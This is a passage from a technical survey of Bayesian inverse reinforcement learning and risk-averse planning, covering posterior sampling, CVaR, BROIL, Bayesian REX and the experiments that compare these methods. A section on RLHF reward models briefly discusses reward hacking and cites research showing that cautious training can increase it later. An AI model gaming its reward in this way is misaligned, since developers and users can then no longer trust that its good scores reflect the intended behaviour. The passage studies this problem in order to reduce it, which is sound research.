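The overall probability of the demonstrations cancels in the ratio of two rewards' posterior probabilities, so it need not be computed. The denominators in the softmax model do not cancel, because they change with the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's formulas absorb them into a constant, while Brown and colleagues recompute them for each proposed reward. An implementer should also recompute them, because without them a reward looks plausible merely for giving every action a high value.

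Computing Q* takes the most work because it requires solving the MDP for every proposal. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces this work by changing the reward in small steps and storing the current optimal policy. For a fixed policy, the action values are linear in the reward, so updating them takes little computation. The sampler re-plans only when some action has a higher value than the policy's action, and it starts from the old policy, which is usually close to the new optimal one.

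They also prove that with N states and a uniform prior, the chain gets close to the posterior in about N² steps, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as the rewards are at most on the order of 1/N. They regard this condition as harmless because the designer can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But if β stays fixed, shrinking the rewards is equivalent to assuming a noisier expert, so the theorem covers only fairly flat posteriors, and the chain may take much longer to explore a sharply peaked one.

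In Brown and colleagues' implementation, the sampler discards the first 500 rewards and keeps only some of the rest, because consecutive samples are similar. Generating their 2,000 samples therefore required solving at least 2,500 MDPs, which is easy for a small grid but infeasible for a video game.

### Choosing one reward to plan with

The simplest way to use a posterior is to plan with its average reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the resulting policy has the smallest average regret. As the first section showed, a policy's average return equals its return under the average reward. Average regret is the average of the best returns for each reward minus the policy's average return, and the learner can't change the first term. Average margin is the policy's average return minus the expert's, which the learner can't change either. So own return, margin and regret all lead to the same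 policy if the designer cares only about averages.

Another option is to use the most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which requires a search but no samples. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) showed that most earlier IRL algorithms fit this framework. For example, Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 is MAP estimation with a perfect expert and a prior that favours rewards near zero. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the average because the posterior typically has several peaks. MAP estimation selects a reward with probability 0.4 over two others with probability 0.3 each, even if the resulting policy is terrible under both of the others.

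The equally weighted average that Lazzati and Metelli (2025) plan with, which they call the reward centroid, also has a formula for imperfect experts. For an expert who follows the softmax model and visits every state, it is, up to scale,

r(s, a) = log [π_E(a | s) / max over b of π_E(b | s)]

where π_E is the expert's policy. The expert's most frequent action scores 0 and rarer actions score less. If gravel is −0.5, an expert with β = 10 goes right from the start 4.9% of the time, so that move scores log(0.049/0.951) = −2.96. This is β times the 0.296 that the move loses in the original building.

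The formula needs no sampler and no model of the environment. With a perfect expert, the designer only has to see each state the expert visits at least once. If there are 20 such states and the rarest appears in 5% of the demonstrations, about 120 demonstrations are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% confidence, provided each has at least as many steps as the environment has states. However, Lazzati and Metelli treat the equal weighting as a mathematical device and don't believe that experts' rewards follow it, so the centroid is a reasonable way to break ties between rewards but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

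Planning with a single reward, however the designer chooses it, ignores how much a policy's return varies across the posterior.

### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) takes into account the spread of a fixed policy's returns across the sampled rewards. At level α, it is the return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability α. With 2,000 equally weighted samples and α = 0.95, it is the 101st-lowest return. VaR is easy to explain and to compute for a finished policy, but it is a poor objective for optimisation.

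VaR does not measure how bad the returns below it are, so it gives a designer no protection against rare catastrophes. For example, a route that earns 100 with probability 0.9 and 70 with probability 0.1 has a VaR of 100 at the 0.9 level. Its VaR would still be 100 if the 70 were minus a million.

It can also penalise hedging. Here are two policies and a coin flip between them, under three equally likely rewards:

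| Policy | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C | VaR at 2/3 | CVaR at 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Y | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The coin flip averages at least 5 under every reward, yet its VaR is half that of the other two policies. When a mixture of two good policies can be worse than either, an algorithm that improves a policy step by step may get stuck at a suboptimal policy. Optimising VaR in effect means choosing which rewards to ignore. With 2,000 samples at α = 0.95, the planner can ignore any 100 of them, and there are about 10¹⁷¹ ways to choose those 100. Brown and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Delage and Mannor that optimising VaR in an MDP with uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for the general problem.

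### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst 1 − α share of the distribution. It falls as the worst returns get worse, and the last column of the table shows that it favours the hedge.

With finitely many samples, the edge of the tail can fall inside a single reward's probability. For the route that earns 100 or 70, the worst 20% consists of the 10% at 70 and another 10% at 100, so the CVaR at 0.8 is 85. Textbooks often define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the VaR. That would give 97 here, because the VaR is 100 and no return exceeds it. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced an approach that calculates VaR while it optimises CVaR. In the form that Brown and colleagues use, which also handles finite samples correctly,

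CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }

The number σ is a trial threshold. Raising it slightly increases the first term by the same amount. It also increases the shortfall for every return below σ, and the formula subtracts these shortfalls, weighted by probability and multiplied by 1/(1 − α). Raising σ therefore increases the formula's value as long as less than a 1 − α share of the probability lies below σ. The best threshold is the VaR, and the formula's value there is the CVaR. In the example with α = 0.8, thresholds of 70, 100 and 110 give values of 70, 85 and 45.

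*Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), by the same two researchers, covers distributions made up of separate scenarios, such as a set of MCMC samples. They worked on investment portfolios, where each scenario is a possible state of the market, while in imitation learning it is a reward the expert might have had.

### BROIL as a linear programme

Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), Brown and colleagues' method, maximises a blend of the average and the tail:

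λ × E[ψ] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α[ψ]

Here ψ is the policy's score, which varies with the unknown reward. At λ = 1 the method is risk-neutral, and at λ = 0 it uses only the tail. Three steps turn this into a linear programme.

1. Take the policy's occupancies u as the unknowns, as LPAL does. Under sampled reward i, with weights wᵢ and probability pᵢ, the policy's own return is ψᵢ = uᵀΦwᵢ, which is linear in u.
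2. Replace CVaR with the formula above and let the solver choose σ together with u.
3. The expression max(0, σ − ψᵢ) isn't linear, so replace it with a new unknown zᵢ that must be at least σ − ψᵢ and at least 0. The objective subtracts zᵢ, so the solver pushes it down until it equals the larger of the two.

The result is:

maximise λ Σ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ) [σ − Σ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α)]

subject to

- zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every sampled reward i
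- the Bellman flow constraint for every state
- u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The occupancies give the policy in the same way as in LPAL. The standard form in the paper's appendix has a plus sign in front of the sum of zᵢ, which would let the solver raise the objective without limit by making zᵢ larger. The correct sign is minus, as in the main text.

Each sampled reward adds one unknown, zᵢ, and one constraint besides zᵢ ≥ 0, so thousands of samples are manageable. Solving a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to draw the samples.

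For the expert-relative form, which Brown and colleagues call baseline regret, the score becomes the margin:

ψᵢ = uᵀΦwᵢ − wᵢ · μE

Subtracting the expert's return shifts the average term by a constant, so it doesn't affect which policy that term favors. In the tail term, it changes which rewards count as bad to those under which the learner trails the expert. A designer could also use regret by subtracting the best possible return for each reward instead of the expert's. An MCMC sampler of the PolicyWalk type has already solved the MDP for each sample, so if the learner will work in the same environment, these best returns require almost no extra computation.

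### The two routes with probabilities

In the earlier choice between a top and a bottom route, three worst-case standards gave three different answers. Suppose now that the posterior probability is 0.9 for reward 1 and 0.1 for reward 2. The top route returns 100 under reward 1 and 70 under reward 2, so its expected return is 97. The bottom route returns 90 under both.

| α | CVaR of top | CVaR of bottom | BROIL takes top when λ is |
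|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94 | 90 | anything |
| 0.7 | 90 | 90 | above 0 |
| 0.8 | 85 | 90 | above 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 90 | above 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 70 | 90 | above 0.74 |

With CVaR alone, the learner switches to the bottom route once α exceeds 0.7. At α = 0.9, the blended score of the top route is 97λ + 70(1 − λ), which exceeds 90 when λ is above 20/27 (about 0.74). Raising α further has no effect, because the worst 10% already consists entirely of reward 2.

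Under the expert-relative form, the learner takes the top route for every α and λ. The expert took that route, so the route's margin is always 0. The bottom route has a margin of −10 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1, which averages −7, and its CVaR cannot be higher than that. The designer still has to choose a standard of comparison after putting probabilities on the rewards, unless λ is 1. If the designer uses regret with α = 0.9 and λ = 0, the learner takes the top route a third of the time, as it does under minimax regret.

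Randomising does not help the own-return learner here, because one route is always at least as good as any mixture. It can help in the building with the red tile. If the gravel-averse reward has probability 0.9, α is 0.9 and λ is 0, the robot still crosses the gravel on 51% of its runs and gets 0.32 under both rewards, just as the maxmin robot did. When λ exceeds 0.54, it always takes the red route.

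### An adversary with a limited budget

CVaR is itself a worst case. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives an equivalent form in which an adversary chooses new probabilities qᵢ for the outcomes. For sampled rewards it reads:

CVaR_α[ψ] = min over q of Σ qᵢψᵢ, where 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/(1 − α) and the qᵢ sum to 1

The adversary can multiply any reward's probability by at most 1/(1 − α), and must take the added probability from other rewards. Its best strategy is to raise probabilities to this limit, starting with the worst reward, until the total reaches 1. This gives the average over the worst 1 − α share of the distribution. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same form but writes α for the size of the tail, so its 0.05 corresponds to 0.95 here. Using 0.05 here by mistake would make a very cautious system nearly risk-neutral.

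This explains the numbers in the two-route table. The two routes tie when reward 2 has a weight of one third, since 100 − 30/3 = 90. At α = 0.7 the adversary can multiply reward 2's probability of 0.1 by 3.33, which raises it to one third. At α = 0.9 it can raise the probability to 1. Setting λ above 0 limits the adversary, because a share λ of the weight must stay on the original posterior. With λ = 0.74, reward 2 gets 0.74 × 0.1 from the posterior and 0.26 from the adversary, which is about one third in total.

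Earlier sections covered the methods at both extremes of α. At α = 0, the adversary can't change anything, and CVaR is the plain average. As α approaches 1, the adversary can put all the weight on any reward with positive probability, and CVaR approaches the policy's return under the worst reward in the posterior's support. With 2,000 equally weighted samples, CVaR equals the return under the worst sample at α = 0.9995, because the tail is then a single sample. The planner is then as cautious as a worst-case planner over those samples, and any limits built into the prior matter as much as the limits of a reward set.

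At moderate levels, the cap reduces the influence of unlikely rewards while still counting severe losses under them, which a maxmin method can't do. A reward that the demonstrations have pushed down to a probability of 0.001 gets at most 2% of the weight at α = 0.95. At that maximum weight, if crossing gravel loses 0.3 under that reward, the tail average falls by only 0.006, but if it loses 1,000, the average falls by 20.

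A designer can recover the adversary's chosen weights qᵢ from the solver by dividing the multipliers on the constraints zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ by 1 − λ. The policy is guarding against the rewards with large weights, and the designer can check whether those rewards are worth guarding against.

### Larger problems

Both halves of this procedure fail in large environments, because sampling needs a new plan for every proposed reward and the linear programme needs a table of states. In July 2026, *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* still described MCMC over rewards as computationally demanding because of the repeated planning, and used parallel computing to address this.

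Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX) avoids planning by changing the evidence. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, ask which of two recorded runs is better. If R(i) is the total reward of run i, the probability that a person prefers run j to run i is

exp(β R(j)) / [exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j))]

Evaluating this only requires adding up rewards along existing runs. Suppose somebody prefers the detour to the straight route. If gravel has a reward of −0.5, the detour earns 1 and the straight route earns 0.5 without discounting, so with β = 10 the probability of that preference is 0.99. If gravel is harmless, both routes earn 1 and the probability is 0.5. Starting from even prior odds, the preference raises the probability that gravel's reward is −0.5 to 67%. A single comparison is weaker evidence than the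 full demonstration, but the model can also use bad runs, and ranking a dozen runs gives 66 pairs.

To evaluate each proposal quickly, Bayesian REX first trains a neural network that turns a video frame into a short list of features. The training tasks include guessing the action between two frames, predicting the next frame, and estimating how much time separates two frames. Brown, Coleman and colleagues then freeze the network and use MCMC to change only the final layer of weights, so the reward is linear in the learned features. They add up the features of each run once and store the totals, so testing a new reward takes only a few multiplications. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. They estimate that one sample from standard Bayesian IRL would take more than ten hours of training on a powerful graphics processor.

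The linear form also makes it quick to evaluate a finished policy. One set of runs gives the policy's feature expectations, and multiplying these by each sampled weight vector gives its distribution of returns. The designer sorts the returns and reads off the VaR, which can expose a policy that has a high average only because it exploits a flaw in the learned reward. Bayesian REX uses VaR only for this check. It trains policies on the average or most probable reward, so the tail does not affect training. Its uncertainty also covers only the last layer, so anything the frozen features miss is missing from every sampled reward.

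Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, bring the tail into training. They optimise the BROIL objective with a policy gradient, a method that runs a neural-network policy and makes the actions that worked well more likely. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record its steps.
2. Score the same runs under every sampled reward to estimate its return vᵢ under each.
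3. Find the threshold σ. The CVaR formula is made of straight segments that meet at the values vᵢ, so it is enough to try each of these values.
4. Give reward i a weight of pᵢ × λ, and add pᵢ × (1 − λ)/(1 − α) if vᵢ is at or below σ.
5. Change the policy to do better under this weighted combination of rewards.

With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95, a reward in the tail counts 21 times as much as an equally probable reward outside it. As the policy improves under the rewards in the tail, other rewards replace them. Scoring the runs many times takes more computation but no extra interaction with the environment, and interaction is usually the bottleneck. The method also doesn't need a model of how actions change the environment.

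The rule in step 4 counts the full weight of the reward at the threshold, even if only part of that weight belongs to the tail, which can distort the update when there are few rewards. In the two-route example with α = 0.8 and λ = 0, the threshold for the top route is 100, so both rewards qualify and the update favours the top route, although CVaR favours the bottom one. The error is negligible with thousands of samples, but with only a handful the designer should give the reward at the threshold just enough weight to bring the tail's total to 1. Javed and colleagues also report that training sometimes became unstable when λ was close to 0. They suspect this happened because rewards enter and leave the tail abruptly, but a smoother risk measure gave similar results.

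Other researchers have kept ordinary demonstrations and looked for a cheaper route to the posterior. It takes long planning to get from a reward to its optimal action values, but the way back is a single step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × average over next states s′ of [max over b of Q*(s′, b)]

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) runs MCMC mainly over action values and calculates the rewards from them. For example, if the action values are 0.36 for moving onto the gravel and 0.9 for moving from there to the dock, and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward for the first move must be 0.36 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.45, which is gravel's −0.5 discounted by one step. Calculating rewards this way removes the inner planning, but MCMC still works poorly when there are many unknowns.

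*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampler with variational inference, which fits a convenient distribution to the posterior by gradient descent. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the action value, along with a code that determines how strongly it correlates with other action values. The correlations matter because raising all the values in a state by the same amount leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged. An earlier variational method (2021) kept only a single estimate of the action values, which made its posterior over rewards much too narrow. This is dangerous for a planner that uses CVaR, because the tail looks safer than it is.

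The new method learns two Atari games from raw pixels. Two of its features matter for safety. It learns its uncertainty only where it has data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding runs from outside the expert's demonstrations. It also approximates the posterior with a bell curve, which fits badly if an object is harmless with probability 0.95 and disastrous otherwise. Bajgar and colleagues mention transformations that would allow skewed distributions, but they use the bell curve in their experiments.

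### Uncertain reward models for language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which optimises the language model against a reward model, a network fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. They usually also penalise the language model for drifting too far from a reference version. Optimising hard against one reward model makes reward hacking more likely, so several groups train an ensemble of reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty.

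*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from three existing rules for combining an ensemble's scores: take the average, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. It argues for a reward model that outputs a full distribution of scores for each response, and gives a formula for converting that distribution into one effective reward. In one of its two derivations, an adversary shifts probability towards low scores. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the overall difference between two distributions, limits this shift, whereas CVaR caps each probability separately. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also builds reward uncertainty into policy training, and obtains the uncertainty either from an ensemble or by prompting a language model.

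Most of these rules apply to one response at a time. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the ensemble's lowest score for each response separately. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. The paper proves that the loss from this choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

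This choice also separates inverse reward design from Huang and colleagues' method, and it can make a system more cautious than BROIL would be. Suppose two reward models score response A at 1 and 0, response B at 0 and 1, and response C at 0.3 and 0.3. Taking the minimum for each response selects C. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 under either reward model. If one of the two models is right about every response, choosing C lowers the average reward by 0.2 with no benefit. If each may be right about different responses, the mixed policy is no longer guaranteed to average 0.5, and C is the safer choice.

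A small ensemble also approximates the posterior poorly. With three equally weighted members, the CVaR equals the minimum for every α of two thirds or more, so a single badly fitted member can determine the result at the usual cautious levels of 0.9 or more. Bayesian REX avoids this by sampling only the last layer, which takes little enough computation to repeat a hundred thousand times.

CVaR can also be applied to random variation in outcomes under a single reward function, rather than to uncertainty about the reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one language model that takes the risk level as an input, so users can change it without retraining. Here the tail is the worst responses the language model might generate for a prompt, all scored by the same reward model. As with RAIL, this protects against unlucky draws, but if the reward model is wrong,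 the language model will avoid the wrong responses.

Caution at one stage of training can also backfire at a later one. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that holding a reasoning model closer to its reference version while it trains on recorded data can increase reward hacking later, when the model trains on its own new responses and these fall outside the reward model's training data. Developers expect this form of caution to make later training safer.

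## Comparing worst-case and posterior-based policies

In theory, maximising CVaR and maximising the worst case differ only in how much freedom the adversary has. Few experiments have measured how much this difference matters, and none of those described here compares a CVaR planner with Huang and colleagues' maxmin planner. The adversaries in these experiments either ignore how likely each reward is or belong to GAIL and its variants.

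### Bounding the regret of a finished policy

The earliest of these comparisons evaluated policies instead of computing them. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed. Before anyone uses it, the robot should be able to bound its regret and should request more demonstrations if the bound is too high.

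The worst-case bound is the largest difference between the expert's total and the policy's total on any single feature. An adversary choosing weights whose absolute values sum to 1 reaches this bound by putting all the weight on that feature. It is a bound on regret only if the expert is optimal.

Their posterior bound takes three steps:

1. Draw rewards from the posterior with MCMC. They ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th reward, which leaves 495.
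2. Compute the policy's regret under each reward.
3. Sort the regrets and read off the value at risk. For a loss, this is the amount that the loss stays within with probability α. To allow for sampling error, they go slightly further into the tail. At α = 0.95, their formula selects the 478th smallest regret instead of the 471st.

They tested the bounds on 200 random 9 by 9 grids with eight terrains, where 30% of moves slipped sideways. One test used the projection algorithm's policies and compared the posterior bounds with the guarantee from Syed and Schapire's theorem:

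| Bound on regret | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, α = 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Posterior, α = 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire's theorem | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

No policy can have a regret above 10 in these grids, because the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1 and the discounted steps add up to 10. The theorem's figures are therefore uninformative, and it would need 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee a regret of at most 0.94. The feature-difference bound was tighter than the theorem's but still often four times as loose as the posterior bounds.

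The test conditions suited the posterior-based method because Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards from the same uniform distribution they used as the prior, and the experts in this test were optimal, consistent with the high β of 100. The 98% success rate shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not that it would work for a person whose preferences and habits are unknown.

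The driving test shows more clearly why an adversary that ignores the evidence can mislead. The demonstration was 100 steps of driving without collisions, with random lane changes. Three policies then had to be ranked by their bounds, where a lower bound means a safer policy:

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Posterior bound, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
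| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. A car that always keeps to the right spends 10 discounted steps in that lane, compared with about 3.3 for one that divides its time equally between three lanes. The worst-case reward can therefore penalize the right lane heavily, even though the expert often drove there. Collisions are rarer than lane use, so policies differ less in their collision counts. The posterior accounts for the expert's actions and ranks the policies correctly.

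This is strong evidence against using a norm ball to judge policies, but the comparison changes two things at once. The posterior method uses the demonstrations and also ignores the most extreme 5% of rewards. Testing a reward set like Huang and colleagues', which excludes rewards that the demonstrations contradict, would have separated the two effects.

### BROIL against LPAL and maximum entropy

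Brown and colleagues compared policies on a small grid with red cells, white cells and an exit. In the single demonstration, the expert reached the exit without entering a red cell. This shows that red is worse than white, but it doesn't show whether a robot starting in the top right corner should take a shortcut through red. They used 2,000 posterior samples and set α to 0.95.

The results depended on the standard of comparison as well as the amount of caution. When BROIL maximised only the CVaR of its own return, it took a short cut through one red cell, because white cells might also be costly and a long detour crosses many of them. It avoided red cells completely when it maximised only the CVaR of its margin over the expert. LPAL also avoided red cells, but it tried to match the expert's feature totals and produced a very random policy that sometimes took a long time to exit. Maximum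 entropy IRL also produced a random policy, which sometimes moved away from the exit.

Both forms of BROIL did better than the other two methods across the posterior, but Brown and colleagues scored all the policies on the same posterior that BROIL optimises. BROIL's linear programme finds the best possible policy for its objective, so no other method could have achieved a higher blend of average and CVaR on the same samples. The test can therefore show only how far behind the other methods were.

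This scoring was meant to avoid depending on one arbitrary true reward, and one reviewer considered it fair for that reason. A more informative test would draw many true rewards, generate a demonstration for each, and score every method on the reward that produced the demonstration. Brown and Niekum had already tested their bounds this way.

### What happened to LPAL

Brown and colleagues modified the LPAL baseline to allow feature weights of either sign, because they did not want to assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature. As with MWAL, this change reduces the algorithm to feature matching and removes its ability to beat a bad expert. The very random policy in the test is therefore evidence against feature matching, but it provides little evidence about LPAL with known signs.

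The published constraints also contain a mistake. Let the gap on a feature be the learner's total minus the expert's. The programme should minimise the largest absolute gap:

minimise B, subject to −B ≤ gap ≤ B for every feature

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Supplementary Materials for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, instead print constraints that amount to

minimise B, subject to B ≤ gap ≤ B for every feature

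These constraints force every gap to equal B. If the expert's totals are 2 and 3 and the learner's are 1 and 2, both gaps are −1, and this programme ranks that result above an exact match.

The mistake may not have affected the result. The expert never entered a red cell, so the learner's gap on red can't be negative, and neither can B. If some policy can match the expert's totals from the learner's starting states, the lowest possible B is 0. Reaching 0 requires an exact match, which also solves the correct programme. Brown, Niekum and Petrik have released the notebook that reproduces the comparison, so anyone repeating it can check which constraints the solver receives.

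Brown and colleagues summarise Huang and colleagues' method as related work but do not test it in their experiments. They criticise LPAL's adversary for using rewards that completely contradict the demonstrations. That criticism applies much less to Huang and colleagues' reward set, so their method would have been harder to outperform than LPAL.

### Machine replacement and running time

In the other BROIL test, a factory decides whether to replace the parts of an ageing machine. There are no demonstrations, only a prior over costs. The cost of replacing parts follows a bell curve. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost distribution has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 cost functions and set α to 0.99.

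At λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaces them in the second and third of the machine's four stages and always replaces them in the last. Intermediate values of λ greatly improve the CVaR with a small loss in average return.

This test did not include a worst-case planner, and it isn't obvious how it could have. The loss from doing nothing has no upper limit, so the true worst case is infinitely bad. A planner that used the worst sample would become more cautious with every additional sample, while CVaR converges as the number of samples grows. This gives CVaR an advantage when no one can set an upper limit on the loss.

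Brown and colleagues compare BROIL's 119 seconds on a 3,600-state grid with the two hours an earlier CVaR method took on a grid of similar size. The earlier method solves a different problem, since it handles chance events under a known reward. They also tested how BROIL scales, using up to thousands of states with 200 rewards and up to thousands of rewards with 100 states. Those tests don't show how long the solver takes when both numbers are large.

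All the reviewers of Brown and colleagues' paper recommended accepting it, but they wanted larger tests. One pointed out that, even though sampling from a posterior is difficult, the planner could have been tested on a large problem with a handwritten prior. Two others asked what happens when the prior or posterior is wrong, and a fourth asked how errors in the MCMC samples affect the policy.

### Larger tests with policy gradients

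Javed and colleagues addressed the problem of scale. In their TrashBot task, a robot collects rubbish in a white area and should stay out of a grey border. The robot's only evidence about the reward is three comparisons between pairs of human-controlled runs. In their Reacher task, a robot arm must reach a target, and a region that no demonstration entered sometimes lies in the way.

The preference-based method in the table fits one reward to the comparisons. Bayesian REX and policy-gradient BROIL use the same kind of posterior, but Bayesian REX plans using only the posterior's average reward.

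| Method | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey border | Reacher: steps in unknown region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Preference-based, one reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Policy-gradient BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

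The most useful comparison is with Bayesian REX, because the main difference is whether the planner accounts for the tail of the reward distribution. In TrashBot, the average of the sampled rewards gave being in the white area about the same weight as collecting rubbish, so the robot had little reason to collect any. Some samples gave the white area a negative weight. A planner that must also do well under those samples can't rely on staying in the white area, so it collects rubbish.

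In Reacher, the average reward gave the unknown region a positive weight. The demonstrations contained no information about that region, so with a symmetric prior its average weight should have been 0, and the positive value probably came from sampling error. Bayesian REX used this weight and often entered the region, while BROIL hedged. A maxmin planner that allowed the region any weight from −1 to 1 would also have avoided it. The test therefore shows that caution helped, but not that CVaR is the best way to provide it.

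Javed and colleagues also trained agents on the Atari game Boxing from three comparisons. BROIL scored 23.9 on average, while the other five methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7.

There are several reasons to treat these margins with care:

- For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the best value of λ, which was 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. Finding the best value requires a measure of success that a designer usually lacks.
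- They reduced the posterior to 20 samples. At α = 0.95, the tail is then the single worst sample, so TrashBot really tested a blend of the average and a worst case.
- Reacher and Boxing used only three random seeds each.
- A second TrashBot table, with the same amount of training, gives BROIL 9.2 pieces of rubbish and 2.04 steps in the border, instead of 8.4 and 0.1. The advantage in rubbish collected holds up, but the near-perfect avoidance of the border does not.

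GAIL did not catch up even with 82 times as much training. It spent only 0.35 steps in the border but collected 3.3 pieces of rubbish. The imitation methods received only the better run from each pair, and in TrashBot one of those runs circled the rubbish without picking it up. Part of BROIL's lead over them therefore comes from learning from comparisons, which show what to avoid as well as what to copy.

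TrashBot is the closest to a direct comparison of average-case and worst-case optimisation because its posterior has 20 samples. Performance was best at λ = 0.8, rather than at either extreme. In another task, however, the policy trained with full caution (λ = 0) had both a lower average and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2. This can only be a failure of optimisation, which may also explain some of the apparent loss in performance from full caution.

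The paper on Bayesian REX by Brown and colleagues contributes less to this comparison because it doesn't test a cautious policy. It reports that planning with the posterior's average reward did as well as or better than leading methods that learn a single reward, which supports its way of inferring rewards.

### Twelve unseen terrains

The choice between a worst-case and a posterior-based method hardly matters when only one reward is unknown. Suppose a robot's direct route crosses one cell of an unseen terrain, whose reward is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The worst case is −1. The worst 10% of values lie between −1 and −0.8, so their average, the CVaR at α = 0.9, is −0.9.

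If the route instead crosses twelve cells, each with a different unseen terrain, the worst case is −12. If the rewards are independent, good values tend to offset bad ones. Each reward has a variance of 1/3, so the total has variance 4 and standard deviation 2. Its distribution is close to a bell curve, whose worst tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, so the CVaR is about −3.5.

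But suppose all twelve terrains are really the same substance in different colours. They then share one value, and the CVaR is 12 × −0.9 = −10.8. The designer might also be unsure whether the values are linked. If each extra step costs 0.1, the longest detour a cautious robot would accept is:

| Assumption about the twelve values | CVaR at 0.9 | Longest detour |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | −3.5 | 35 steps |
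| 10% chance that all share one value | −5.2 | 52 steps |
| 20% chance that all share one value | −6.8 | 68 steps |
| All share one value | −10.8 | 108 steps |
| No assumption (maxmin) | −12 in the worst case | 120 steps |

Assuming independence accounts for most of the difference between −3.5 and −12. Ignoring the most extreme values accounts for only the step from −12 to −10.8. The effect of independence grows with the number of unknowns, because the CVaR of independent values grows with the square root of that number, while the worst case grows in proportion to it. With 100 terrains, the CVaR is about −10 and the worst case is about −100.

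The demonstrations can't show whether the independence assumption is right, because the expert never encountered any of these terrains. There are often reasons to doubt it. The expert may have avoided all of them for the same reason, or one faulty sensor may be reporting ordinary floor as twelve new materials. Even a 10% chance of a common cause raises the tail loss by about half, so a designer who treats unknown features as independent should be able to say why.

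Taking the worst posterior sample doesn't avoid the problem. If the values are independent, the worst of 2,000 samples would typically be around −6.6. A planner that used this sample would look like a worst-case planner but would still depend on the assumption that the values are independent.

### How a posterior can be wrong

Brown and Niekum tested wrong values of β with a demonstrator that took a random action 20% of the time. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds that were tighter than the worst-case bound. At β = 50, the bounds looked tighter but were often below the true regret.

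A learner that trusts the expert too much underestimates the loss from mistakes, and one that trusts the expert too little is more cautious than necessary. Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the worse one loses 0.1. If the expert picks at random 20% of the time, it takes the worse action 10% of the time. In the softmax model, these 9-to-1 odds mean that β times the loss equals ln 9, or about 2.2. A learner that assumes β = 50 therefore estimates the loss at 0.044, less than half its true size. With β = 10, it estimates 0.22, more than twice the true loss.

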